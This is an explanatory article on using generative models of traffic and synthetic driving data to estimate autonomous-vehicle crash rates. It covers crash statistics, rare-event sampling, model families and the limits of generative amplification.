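# Using synthetic driving data to estimate how often autonomous vehicles crash

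## What crash risk is and why road records cannot measure it quickly

Software drives an autonomous vehicle, with no human at the controls. The vehicle's crash risk is the chance that it will crash over some amount of driving. Researchers usually express this as a crash rate, the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so a fleet with 3 crashes in 1 million miles has a rate of 3 per million miles. Crashes are so rare that a vehicle has often driven too few miles for researchers to estimate its rate with much certainty. Researchers therefore use records of real traffic to train generative models, which are programs that learn the patterns in a set of examples and produce new examples like them. The researchers then simulate far more driving than anyone recorded and count the dangerous events.

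Human drivers in Michigan had 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile between 2016 and 2021, or one crash in about 333,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take roughly 25 years to cover that distance. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rate, which comes from state records, as its benchmark.

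Crash rates depend on what one counts. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The larger number is the right benchmark for a company that counts only its own vehicles' crashes and miles. Police reports also miss many crashes. For 2024 the National Safety Council (NSC), a US non-profit, estimated 13.1 million crashes of all kinds, while the police reported 6.18 million.

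### Near misses, driving records and the tail

A near miss is an encounter that came close to a crash by some stated measure but did not become one, as when a driver brakes hard and stops a metre short of a cyclist. One common measure is time to collision (TTC), the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind a van travelling at 10, the gap closes by 5 metres every second, so the TTC is 4 seconds. TTC does not capture every danger, because a car following two metres behind the van at the same speed has no TTC, although its driver could do almost nothing if the van braked.

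Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. Liu and colleagues used PET to study how Autoware, an open-source driving program, treated pedestrians at a marked crossing. In 140 of 150 simulated runs, the vehicle waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left, and in six it entered less than one second later.

Near misses are attractive as a measure because they are more common than crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. But the paper notes that researchers have not agreed on how low a time to collision (TTC) must be to signal danger, and that many encounters with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely. A count of near misses therefore does not by itself give a crash rate.

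SHRP2 is an example of naturalistic driving data, which vehicles, roadside sensors or drones record in ordinary traffic with no staged events. From another such dataset, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins, in which a car changes lanes in front of another. They worked out how often each combination of distance and speed difference between the two cars occurs. This gave them a small base distribution, meaning the probabilities that a model assigns to traffic situations and behaviour as they would occur on the road. Most cut-ins leave plenty of room. Those in which a much slower car cuts in a few metres ahead lie in the tail, the part of a distribution that holds its rarest and most extreme values and where crashes lie.

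Liu and colleagues rated a cut-in as high-risk if the following vehicle would have to brake harder than human drivers do in 99% of such events. About 117 of the 11,701 recorded cut-ins meet that threshold. For braking harder than any in the record, a model must extrapolate.

### How many miles a crash rate takes

If a vehicle's true rate is λ crashes per mile, and one crash does not make another more likely, its chance of driving *n* miles without a crash is e^(−λ*n*). To be 95% sure that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that takes about 3/λ crash-free miles, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At the Michigan rate, this is 1 million miles.

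This test often fails vehicles that are safer than human drivers. A vehicle that crashes half as often as a human has a 78% chance of crashing at least once in those million miles and so failing. Even a vehicle that crashes a tenth as often fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing one crash raises the required distance to about 1.6 million miles.

Passing the test sets only an upper limit on the crash rate. Measuring the rate requires counting crashes. A count of *x* crashes varies randomly by about √*x*, so the standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is 1/√*x*. A standard error of 10% takes 100 crashes, or about 33 million miles at the Michigan rate. The safer the vehicle, the more miles this takes. In Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic, Autoware crashed about 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, a thousand times the human rate, so 33,000 miles would be enough.

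Fatal crashes are about 300 times rarer than the crashes in the Michigan figure. In its latest estimate, published on 10 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put deaths on US roads in the first half of the year at 16,750, or 1.02 per 100 million miles (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). NHTSA (2026) estimated a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, and its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports 1.19 for 2024.

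These are death rates, and one crash can kill several people. In 2024, 39,254 people died in 36,297 fatal crashes, which is about 0.94 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would then need to drive about 320 million miles without a fatal crash, and estimating the rate with a 10% standard error would take about 10.6 billion miles. For a single fleet, the better benchmark is the number of vehicles in fatal crashes, about 1.4 per 100 million miles, which reduces the two distances to roughly 210 million and 6.9 billion miles.

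### What driverless fleets have already shown

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, made this kind of calculation well known in 2016 with *Driving to Safety*. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The table shows the distances they calculated from the 2013 rates for human drivers, all at 95% confidence.

| Aim of the test drive | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
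|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling vehicles, and that they would also need other methods, including simulation.

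By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its vehicles were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For crashes that set off an airbag, the rates were 0.29 for Waymo and 1.61 for human drivers.

Waymo vehicles had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where the human rate would have produced about 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 crashes per million miles, a fourteenfold range. But the whole interval is far below the human rate of 0.21, so the data show that Waymo has fewer of these crashes per mile, even though they don't measure its own rate well.

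This answer came sooner than the RAND table might suggest because the gap is large. In Kalra and Paddock's formula, the distance needed is proportional to (1 − *A*)/*A*², where *A* is the fraction by which the vehicle improves on the human rate. Detecting a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, nineteen times the distance for a 20% reduction. Detecting a reduction of 80% or more would take a small fraction of either distance.

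Waymo does not yet test whether its vehicles have fewer fatal crashes, because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives. It has driven 271 million miles. Under the rule of three, showing a rate below the national one takes 210 million miles if no fatal crash occurs in that distance, and about 330 million if one does. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads, so it is not directly comparable to the rate for a city taxi service on surface streets. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need more than 25 years to measure a human-level rate of fatal crashes with a 10% standard error.

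Smaller categories also have too little data. Waymo vehicles had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had about 13, but chance could explain the difference. The figures also combine every software release and come from cities with hardly any snow. A new release, or a service in a new climate, starts with no miles of its own, and a developer wants to know its risk before it drives among the public.

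### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that crash risk is hard to measure because driving combines rare events with a very large number of variables. If the only problem were too few crashes to count, driving more miles would solve it.

The number of cases needed to cover a situation grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Testing ten values of each variable takes 100 cases with two variables and 10 billion with ten. Describing a cut-in with only two variables requires heavy simplification. A real drive involves the positions and speeds of many road users, who may react to each other, as well as the road layout, weather and light.

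Rarity also makes training harder. A model adjusts itself a little after each batch of examples, and most driving examples contain no information about danger, so they add noise to the adjustment and, on average, no signal. Liu and Feng compare an adjustment that averages over all the examples with one that keeps only the contributions from dangerous ones. Both are correct on average, but the first has a variance at least 1/ρ times as large, where ρ is the share of dangerous examples. If one example in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. The result assumes that the strength of the training signal does not depend on whether an example is dangerous, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training.

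Crashes are rare and driving involves many variables, and each problem makes the usual method for handling the other less effective. Deep learning copes well with many variables, but it needs many examples of what it is learning. Statisticians have long studied rare events by sampling them more often than they occur and correcting for it, but the variance of those methods can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most tests of this type had therefore covered only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

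Li and colleagues mention the combination of a slippery road, a late reaction and poor visibility. Suppose a crash requires all three, and each occurs 1% of the time. If they are independent, they coincide once in a million moments. If drivers always react late when visibility is poor, and slippery roads remain independent of both, they coincide once in 10,000. The risk is a hundred times higher in the second case, but a record of a few thousand moments would probably contain no such coincidence in either case, so it could not show which assumption is right. Because these events are so rare, small errors in a model also matter. If the true probability of a dangerous swerve is one in a million, a model that overstates it by one in 100,000 overstates the danger elevenfold.

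### From a small record to an estimated rate

To estimate risk from synthetic driving, researchers first record ordinary traffic, perhaps a few weeks of video from one intersection. They fit a generative model to the record, so that the model's base distribution resembles the recorded traffic. Then they sample rollouts from the model. Each rollout is a stretch of simulated driving, generated step by step, in which the vehicle under test (the one whose risk they want to know) drives among simulated road users called background vehicles. They count the crashes, or the near misses, over all the rollouts. From the count and the simulated distance, they infer a crash rate for real roads and state how uncertain it is. Some groups also compare the simulator's crash rate for human drivers with real crash records, as Liu and colleagues did with the Michigan rate.

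Estimating crash risk from synthetic driving data introduces two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from drawing finitely many samples. Running a hundred times as many rollouts cuts it to a tenth, so computers can make it very small. Model error is the gap between the learned distribution and the real one, and more rollouts do not reduce it.

A model that fits a small record perfectly can still have a large error. Suppose that one driver in 10,000 at an intersection runs the red light, and that the record covers 20,000 drivers. On average it will contain two offenders, but about one such record in seven will contain four or more, and about one in seven will contain none. A model that copies a record with four offenders simulates red-light running at twice the real rate. A billion simulated crossings would estimate that doubled rate with a standard error of about 0.2% of its value. A model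 that copies a record with no offenders would never produce one, however long the simulation ran. To do better, a generative model has to get information about the missing drivers from the rest of the record or from assumptions that its designers built in.

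## How generative models produce new driving behaviour

"Synthetic driving data" can mean three things, depending on whether the model imitates the traffic around the vehicle under test, the traffic and the vehicle together, or the rows of a table of past crashes. Only a model of the surrounding traffic, with the vehicle's real software driving in it, can be used to estimate how often the vehicle would crash with a new software release.

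### Three designs and the risk each can estimate

When researchers model only the traffic, the vehicle's real software receives the simulated positions of other road users, or simulated sensor readings, and decides what to do, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware. Because the software is separate from the traffic model, a developer can test each new release in the same simulated traffic. Researchers can use this design to estimate how often a release would crash in traffic like the recorded traffic. The estimate is only as good as the traffic model, which has usually learned from people driving among other people. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* that human drivers may behave differently around an autonomous vehicle.

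A model can also learn the behaviour of the autonomous vehicle itself. Researchers train it on logs of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic, then sample the behaviour of both without running the vehicle's software. This would suit outsiders who don't have the company's code, and parts of the approach already exist. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), several groups have modelled autonomous vehicles from public recordings, and Waymo's dataset has become the dominant source. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies a statistical model of crash risk to car-following data that a Waymo vehicle recorded in 2019.

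A vehicle sampled from the model drives like the software release recorded in the training data. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* notes that even perfectly measured trajectories would show an "outdated slice" of how autonomous vehicles behave. A model trained on 2019 logs can estimate the risk of the 2019 software in the places where it drove, but not the risk of newer software, however many miles it generates. It can also miss flaws in the 2019 software. If that software misreads an unusual kind of trailer that never appears in the logs, the model cannot learn the flaw, whereas running the real software in a simulation with such a trailer would reveal it.

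Tables of crash records contain no motion. Each row describes a crash, or a stretch of road, by features such as the speed limit, the hour and the driver's age. In *A Generative Deep Learning Approach for Crash Severity Modeling with Imbalanced Data*, Chen, Pu and colleagues (2024) used records of 157,080 crashes in Washington State, 81 of them fatal. They trained a classifier on 70% of the table, and it identified none of the 24 fatal crashes in the rest. They then used a generative model to add synthetic fatal crashes until both classes were the same size. The best version's training table had 57 real fatal crashes, 57 synthetic ones and 114 non-fatal ones. The new classifier identified 21 of the 24 fatal crashes, but it also labelled about 8,100 of the 47,100 non-fatal crashes as fatal.

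Such a table can help researchers study which conditions make a crash more likely to kill someone. It doesn't show how often crashes are fatal, because half its rows are fatal crashes, while the real share is about one in 1,900. An analyst who knows the real share can correct for this by subtracting about 7.6 from the constant term of the classifier used here, a logistic regression. But the real share comes from the 81 recorded crashes, and the synthetic rows add no information about it.

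Tables of crash counts have the same problem. In *Enhancing Crash Frequency Modeling Based on Augmented Multi-Type Data*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) divided a stretch of Interstate 5 into 17,856 combinations of road segment, direction and hour of the day. In 2019, 84.8% of them had no crashes. The group added 12,428 synthetic records with crashes, so that half of all records had at least one. This raises the average from 0.21 crashes per record to about 0.68, if the synthetic records resemble the real ones with crashes.

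Much other work deliberately makes danger more frequent, because it aims to test or train vehicles. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found that most were about producing or analysing test scenes. The CrashSim system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) produced more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes. The generator in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) caused substantially more collisions in one-way traffic than a baseline, which had collisions in 1.7% to 4.5% of runs. Even the baseline rate is not an estimate of real risk, because human drivers crash far less often.

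*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes models of ordinary traffic from generators of dangerous scenes by their training objectives. A model *p* of ordinary traffic, with adjustable parameters θ, maximises Σ log *p*_θ(*x*), the total log-probability that it gives to the recorded scenes *x*. A generator of dangerous scenes maximises the average of *g*(*F*(*x*)), where *F* is the vehicle's software and *g* scores how bad the outcome was. The first objective rewards a model for matching how often scenes occur, while the second rewards it for producing scenes with bad outcomes, however unlikely those scenes are.

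### One behaviour model, step by step

Yan and colleagues trained NeuralNDE, a model of ordinary traffic, on data from a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors there logged the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The model generates traffic in steps of 0.4 seconds.

1. The program collects the positions and headings of up to 32 vehicles over the last five steps, or two seconds. It adds sines and cosines of each number at several frequencies, which helps the network pick up small differences.
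2. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, processes all the vehicles together. A language model splits text into units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here each vehicle is a token. In each of four layers, the network works out how much every vehicle matters to every other one and mixes their descriptions accordingly. In this way a car waiting at the entrance takes account of a car coming round the circle.
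3. The network outputs a Gaussian, or bell curve, for where each vehicle will be next. The mean is the most likely position and the variance expresses the uncertainty.
4. The program draws a random position from each Gaussian. In the same situation, a driver may therefore give way in one rollout and pull out in another.
5. The program moves every vehicle to its new position, drops the oldest step from the history, adds the newest and starts again.

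In the paper's general description, the Gaussian is a distribution over each vehicle's next action, such as its acceleration and rate of turn, and equations of motion convert the action into a new position. For simplicity, the version that Yan and colleagues built predicts positions directly, five steps ahead. A rollout begins with two seconds of recorded traffic. New vehicles then arrive at random, at rates taken from the recorded traffic, and leave at the exits. Simulating an hour of traffic takes 9,000 steps.

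The network learns by comparing its predictions with what the recorded vehicles did. The penalty for each predicted number is ln σ + (μ − *a*)²/2σ², where μ is the predicted mean, σ the predicted standard deviation and *a* the true value. Suppose the network predicts that a car will move 4 metres, and the car moves 5. The penalty is 1.31 if σ is 0.5 metres, 0.50 if σ is 1 metre, and 1.15 if σ is 3 metres. Because the penalty rises when σ is too small or too large, training pushes σ towards the size of the typical error.

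Some of the Gaussian's assumptions matter for crashes. The program draws each vehicle's position independently of the others, given the past, so two drivers who reach the same gap together can respond to each other only at the next step. The Gaussian also has only one peak. If half the drivers at an entrance stop and half drive on, it centres on a slow creep forward that hardly anyone chooses. Yan and colleagues suggest predicting several Gaussians instead of one.

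Errors in the tail of the distribution are harder to fix. Under a Gaussian, a move more than five standard deviations from the mean in one direction occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. That frequency follows from the formula, whether or not the recorded data contain any such move. If real drivers swerve or brake that hard once in 100,000 moments, the model will understate how often they do so 35-fold, while still fitting everyday driving well.

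### How small errors build up

During training, the network predicts from recorded history. In a rollout it predicts from history that it generated itself, so its errors carry over into the next prediction. If the network places a car 2 centimetres too far left at every step, after ten seconds the car is half a metre off its line, close to the next lane. Few recorded cars were in that position, so the network has little training data for it and its next prediction is likely to be worse. Other simulated drivers react to the misplaced car, which spreads the error. Yan and colleagues list the results as cars leaving the road, unrealistic collisions and sometimes the collapse of the whole simulation.

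Errors can build up quickly over a long rollout. Let ε be the chance, at each step, that a rollout leaves the situations covered by the model's training data, and assume that it never returns. Over *T* steps, it then spends on average about ε*T*²/2 steps outside those situations, so doubling the length of the rollout roughly quadruples that number. If ε is one in 100,000, an hour-long rollout of 9,000 steps spends about 400 steps, or more than two and a half minutes, outside them. Real models can recover from some errors, so this is a pessimistic case.

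At the Ann Arbor roundabout, vehicles crash about once in 8,300 kilometres, so even rare errors by a behaviour network distort the simulated crash rate. If a vehicle takes ten seconds, or 25 simulation steps, to drive 100 metres through the roundabout, there is one real crash in roughly 2 million vehicle-steps. A network that causes one false crash in every million vehicle-steps would add two false crashes for each real one. Yan and colleagues found that their behaviour network alone could produce crashes unrealistically often, so they added a separate correction fitted to police crash records.

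### Autoencoders and adversarial networks

NeuralNDE's Gaussian gives an explicit probability for every move it samples. Researchers need these probabilities to sample dangerous events more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling. Only some other families of generative model provide them. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) groups these families by training method. Some maximise the exact probability of the data, some maximise a lower bound on it, and some train two networks against each other and never calculate it.

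A variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of its training data. Its encoder network compresses each recorded example into a few numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder network rebuilds the example from that code. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number, and the program samples the code from the distributions they define. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for differences between these distributions and a simple reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. To generate a new example, the program samples a code from the reference distribution and decodes it.

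The model's exact probability for an example *x* is an average over every code that could have produced it, which takes too much computation to calculate. Training instead uses the inequality log *p*(*x*) ≥ E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − KL, where *z* is the code, E is the average over the codes that the encoder assigns to *x*, and KL measures how far those codes lie from the reference distribution. This gives a lower bound on the probability, which a user can tighten by averaging over many codes. The main weakness for risk estimation is how the decoder fills the space between recorded examples. A code halfway between a gentle lane change and an abrupt one decodes to something in between, which may be a manoeuvre that drivers never make.

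A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into examples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. The discriminator *D* learns to maximise the average of log *D*(*x*) over real examples *x* plus the average of log(1 − *D*(*x̃*)) over generated examples *x̃*, while the generator learns to produce examples to which *D* assigns a high probability. Generating an example takes one pass through the generator. A GAN gives no probability for the examples it generates, because it learns only to make them pass for real.

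Training can be unstable, and a generator may produce only a few kinds of example that reliably fool the discriminator, a failure known as mode collapse. Rare events are the easiest to neglect. If an event makes up one in 10,000 examples and the discriminator is trained on 32 real examples at a time, the event appears in about one batch in 300, so a generator that never produces it receives almost no penalty. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) reduces the problem by replacing the discriminator with a critic that estimates how far probability would have to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. TimeGAN, a version for sequences, trains the generator against the discriminator on compressed codes and adds a penalty that keeps events in a realistic order.

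In adversarial imitation, the generator is a model of driving behaviour and the discriminator scores the rollouts it produces. This addresses the build-up of errors directly, because training penalises the model for drifting off course over several steps even if each step looked reasonable. Yan and colleagues trained NeuralNDE on the sum of the Gaussian penalty and an adversarial penalty, so the model still gives a probability for each sampled move, which a pure GAN would not.

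The discriminator evaluates one vehicle's path at a time, so it cannot detect when two cars follow believable paths but pass impossibly close to each other. Near misses and crashes depend on how vehicles move relative to one another.

### Flows, diffusion models and motion tokens

A normalizing flow turns random numbers from a simple distribution into data through a series of reversible steps, which makes it possible to compute the exact probability density of any output. Suppose a flow generates speeds in metres per second by drawing *z* from a standard Gaussian and computing *x* = 10 + 2*z*. A speed of 14 corresponds to *z* = 2, where the Gaussian has a density of 0.054. Multiplying *z* by 2 spreads the same probability over twice the range, so the density at 14 is half of that, 0.027. Real flows do the same in many dimensions with neural networks in place of the formula, and they train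 by maximising the probability density of the recorded data.

A normalizing flow gives the exact probability of a behaviour under the model, but that can differ from how often the behaviour occurs on real roads. If a flow starts from a Gaussian and stretches space by no more than a fixed factor, its tails stay about as thin as a Gaussian's, even if real driving has heavier tails. Because every step must be reversible, flows also tend to connect clearly separate groups of behaviour, such as stopping and driving on, with a thin bridge of implausible cases.

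Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to a recorded example, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. To generate an example, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, which takes many passes through the network. Chen, He and colleagues compressed their crash records with an autoencoder and then used this method on them. Of the five generators they compared, theirs covered the variety of the real records best, but it scored only 0.48 out of 1 on that measure.

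A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of what it generates. A user can calculate that probability by solving an equation that traces the example back to noise, but this takes a lot of computation and must be repeated at every step of a long rollout. Developers can also steer the denoising towards a goal, such as making two paths cross. Steering is convenient for testing, but it changes how often events occur, so a crash count from a steered model cannot be used to estimate the crash rate until someone corrects for the steering.

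Some traffic models predict motion as discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts words. The designers list perhaps a thousand short moves, each describing how a vehicle's position and heading change over a fraction of a second. The network uses the recent history to assign each move a probability. Training raises the probability of the move the recorded vehicle made. To generate a stretch of simulated traffic, called a rollout, the program draws a move for each vehicle, updates the scene and repeats. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of all the moves in it.

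A model that chooses from a list of moves can give 49% probability to stopping, 49% to driving on, and almost none to anything in between, which a single Gaussian cannot do. But it cannot produce a swerve sharper than any move on the list. The network also gives a little probability to moves that no driver would make, and over thousands of steps some of these occur. Developers of language models often avoid such errors by sampling only from the most probable tokens. In a traffic model, this can remove the events that matter for risk. If one driver in 10,000 runs a red light, and the program discards the least likely 0.1% of moves, simulated drivers may never run one. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* found a similar effect in its baseline, which kept only the six most likely types of motion and so under-represented rare, dangerous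 ones.

### A comparison on recorded cut-ins

*Evaluation of Different Generative Models* (Mammen, Kayatas and Bestle, 2025) compared a VAE, a basic GAN, a WGAN and a TimeGAN on the same driving data. Mammen and Kayatas worked at Mercedes-Benz. The data came from a fleet of test vehicles that had recorded more than 8,000 cut-ins, mostly at 20 to 35 metres per second. Each cut-in consisted of 100 time points, each giving the speed of the car cutting in and its sideways position relative to the lane.

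To imitate a shortage of data, the researchers trained each model on a random quarter of the cut-ins, about 2,000. They then had each model generate as many cut-ins as the full record contained, and compared the generated set with the full record. One score, MiVo, is the average distance from each generated cut-in to the nearest real one, plus the variance of the distances from each real cut-in to the nearest generated one. The Hungarian distance pairs every generated cut-in with a different real one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Lower values are better on both measures.

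| Model | Training time | Generation time | MiVo | Hungarian distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 min | 11.5 ms | 0.155 | 0.246 |
| GAN | 2 h 48 min | 4.6 ms | 0.253 | 0.326 |
| WGAN | 2 h 55 min | 4.5 ms | 0.254 | 0.298 |
| TimeGAN | 19 h 45 min | 129 ms | 0.265 | 0.344 |

Of the four models, the VAE scored best on both measures and trained fastest. Its paths were smooth enough to use directly in a simulator, while the other models' paths were noisy and needed cleaning first. All four closely matched the distribution of sideways positions, but only the VAE reproduced the full distribution of speeds. The WGAN missed some peaks in the speed distribution, and the basic GAN and TimeGAN missed important ones. Mammen and colleagues point out that such gaps would make a simulation overstate or understate how often a driver-assistance system fails, depending on how dangerous the missing cut-ins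 are.

The result supports using the VAE to reproduce typical cut-ins from about 2,000 examples, but it is weak evidence about dangerous ones. Both scores combine all the cut-ins, so a model could omit the most abrupt 1% and score almost as well. A model that merely copied its training examples would also do well on MiVo, because the full record includes those examples and each copy would be at zero distance from the nearest real cut-in. The researchers did not run a driver-assistance system on the generated cut-ins, so they could not compare failure rates.

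The models also generated only the sideways position and the speed. How dangerous a cut-in is depends heavily on the distance between the two cars, which a simulation would have to get from somewhere else. Each generated path is fixed, so the other car can't respond if the vehicle under test brakes early, whereas in NeuralNDE it could respond at the next step.

Mammen and colleagues ranked one VAE and three kinds of GAN on one manoeuvre. They left out normalizing flows because they considered them less effective at capturing several distinct kinds of behaviour, and diffusion models because generating scenes on a large scale with them takes a lot of computation.

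### Models that generate what the sensors see

NeuralNDE produces the positions and headings of vehicles, which are enough to test how the driving software plans a path through traffic. But a crash can also begin when the software fails to detect a pedestrian in its camera images because the sun is low. To include such failures, the simulator has to produce sensor data. World models do this by learning to predict how a scene will look next, given how it looked before and what the vehicle does.

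A typical world model compresses camera images, and sometimes distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar), into a latent code. A second network predicts the next code from the previous ones and the vehicle's action, and a decoder turns the predicted code back into images. If the vehicle's real software receives those images and chooses the next action, the world model replaces both the traffic model and the graphics of an ordinary simulator.

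*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) compares 14 generative driving models, about half of which use diffusion. One difficulty is keeping the generated sensor data consistent. If a generated lidar scan shows a van one metre from where the camera image shows it, the driving software may react to a mismatch that would not occur on the road. OmniGen and BEVWorld deal with this by representing the lidar and camera data on one shared overhead map and generating both from it.

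Small errors build up in these models too, because an error in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Over a long rollout, the scene can become unrealistic. Epona, one of the models in the survey, predicts change over time separately from generating fine detail. LongDWM is meant to generate video of unlimited length, and uses fine-grained motion to supervise a coarser model.

Orbis uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network learns which direction to move noise to turn it into data. Its developers found this more stable over long rollouts than predicting discrete tokens, and the model needed no maps or depth measurements for training. However, flow matching is less convenient for reweighting rare events because it does not directly provide explicit probabilities, as token prediction does.

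Zeng and Dong note that better-looking images, or more accurate predictions of recorded drives, do not necessarily lead to safer driving when the software is in control. Estimating a crash rate also requires events in the generated video to occur as often as they do on real roads. A world model could render a child running into the street perfectly but generate that event ten times too often. Many of these models also let users place vehicles or choose the weather, so the frequency of those conditions depends on what users choose.

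Some models predict the vehicle's own motion along with that of other road users. GenAD, which Zeng and Dong describe, samples possible futures for all of them to plan a route. If researchers estimated risk with such a model without running the vehicle's real software, they would again be measuring the behaviour in the logs the model learned from.

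## Whether a larger synthetic sample holds more information

Simulating more driving than anyone recorded improves an estimate of crash risk only if the assumptions built into the generative model add correct information that the recorded data lacks. Particle physicists have studied this problem most closely. Detailed simulations of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva, take so much computing time that physicists train generative models on a modest number of simulated collisions and use the models to produce more.

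### The objection and the reply

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2021), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that generated data cannot hold more information than the data the model was trained on. Their example is the mass of the top quark, a heavy particle. Suppose a simulation with the mass set to 173 GeV produces a sample that a mass of 175 GeV could have produced about as easily. Generating more collisions with a model trained on that sample would not help determine which mass was used.

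A traffic record can fit very different rates of a rare event about equally well. A record of 20,000 drivers will contain exactly one red-light runner 27% of the time if one driver in 10,000 runs the light, and 30% of the time if one in 40,000 does. So an analyst who finds one runner can hardly tell which rate is right, even though one is four times the other.

The formal argument uses the data processing inequality from information theory. The unknown quantity θ influences the training data, the training data shape the model, and the model produces the generated data. Since θ affects the generated data only through the training data, I(θ; generated data) ≤ I(θ; training data), where I is the mutual information, which measures how much a dataset reduces uncertainty about θ.

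A model can add information to the data it is fitted to if its assumptions are true. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, illustrate this with ten points drawn from a parabola. To estimate where the parabola is lowest, an analyst can take the lowest of the ten points, or fit a parabola to all ten and calculate its minimum. The fit comes much closer because it uses the knowledge that the curve is a parabola.

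A neural network assumes much less, roughly that the distribution is smooth. If recorded drivers leave gaps of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds, a smooth model also produces gaps of 1.1 and 1.3, which real drivers almost certainly leave too. But assuming smoothness does not reveal a small group of drivers who behave quite differently. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn a feature missing from its training data.

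### What 100 training points were worth

Physicists call the gain amplification and express it as an amplification factor, G. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2026) defines G using a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the true and the estimated share of points in some range. With an unlimited generated sample, the only error left is the model's own. If n_equiv real points would give an error of the same size, and the model learned from n_train points, then G = n_equiv/n_train. A model trained on 1,000 points with a G of 5 is as accurate on that measure as 5,000 real points. If G is below 1, the training data alone would give a better estimate.

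In *GANplifying Event Samples*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021) measured the gain on a distribution they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. It had two normal peaks, centred on −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. They drew 100 points from it and trained a GAN on them. Then they divided the number line into 10, 20 or 50 ranges of equal true probability and compared the share of generated points in each range with the true share.

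The error fell as the GAN generated more points, and levelled off between 1,000 and 10,000. The error from 10,000 generated points matched that from 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of ranges, which puts G between 1.5 and 5. For comparison, Butter and colleagues also fitted a curve that they knew to have two normal humps, which left five numbers to estimate. This fit was as accurate as about 300 real points with 10 ranges and close to 1,000 with 50. The GAN gained less than the fit, as expected of a model that assumes the curve is smooth but doesn't assume its exact shape.

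The gain also held in five dimensions, where a GAN trained on 500 points from a shell reached a G of nearly four. But in a two-dimensional version, the improvement was largest where the points were densest. Even with 50 ranges, each holds 2% of the probability, whereas a vehicle at the Ann Arbor roundabout crashes in roughly one simulation step in 2 million. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fill gaps between common events, but it provides little evidence about events as rare as crashes.

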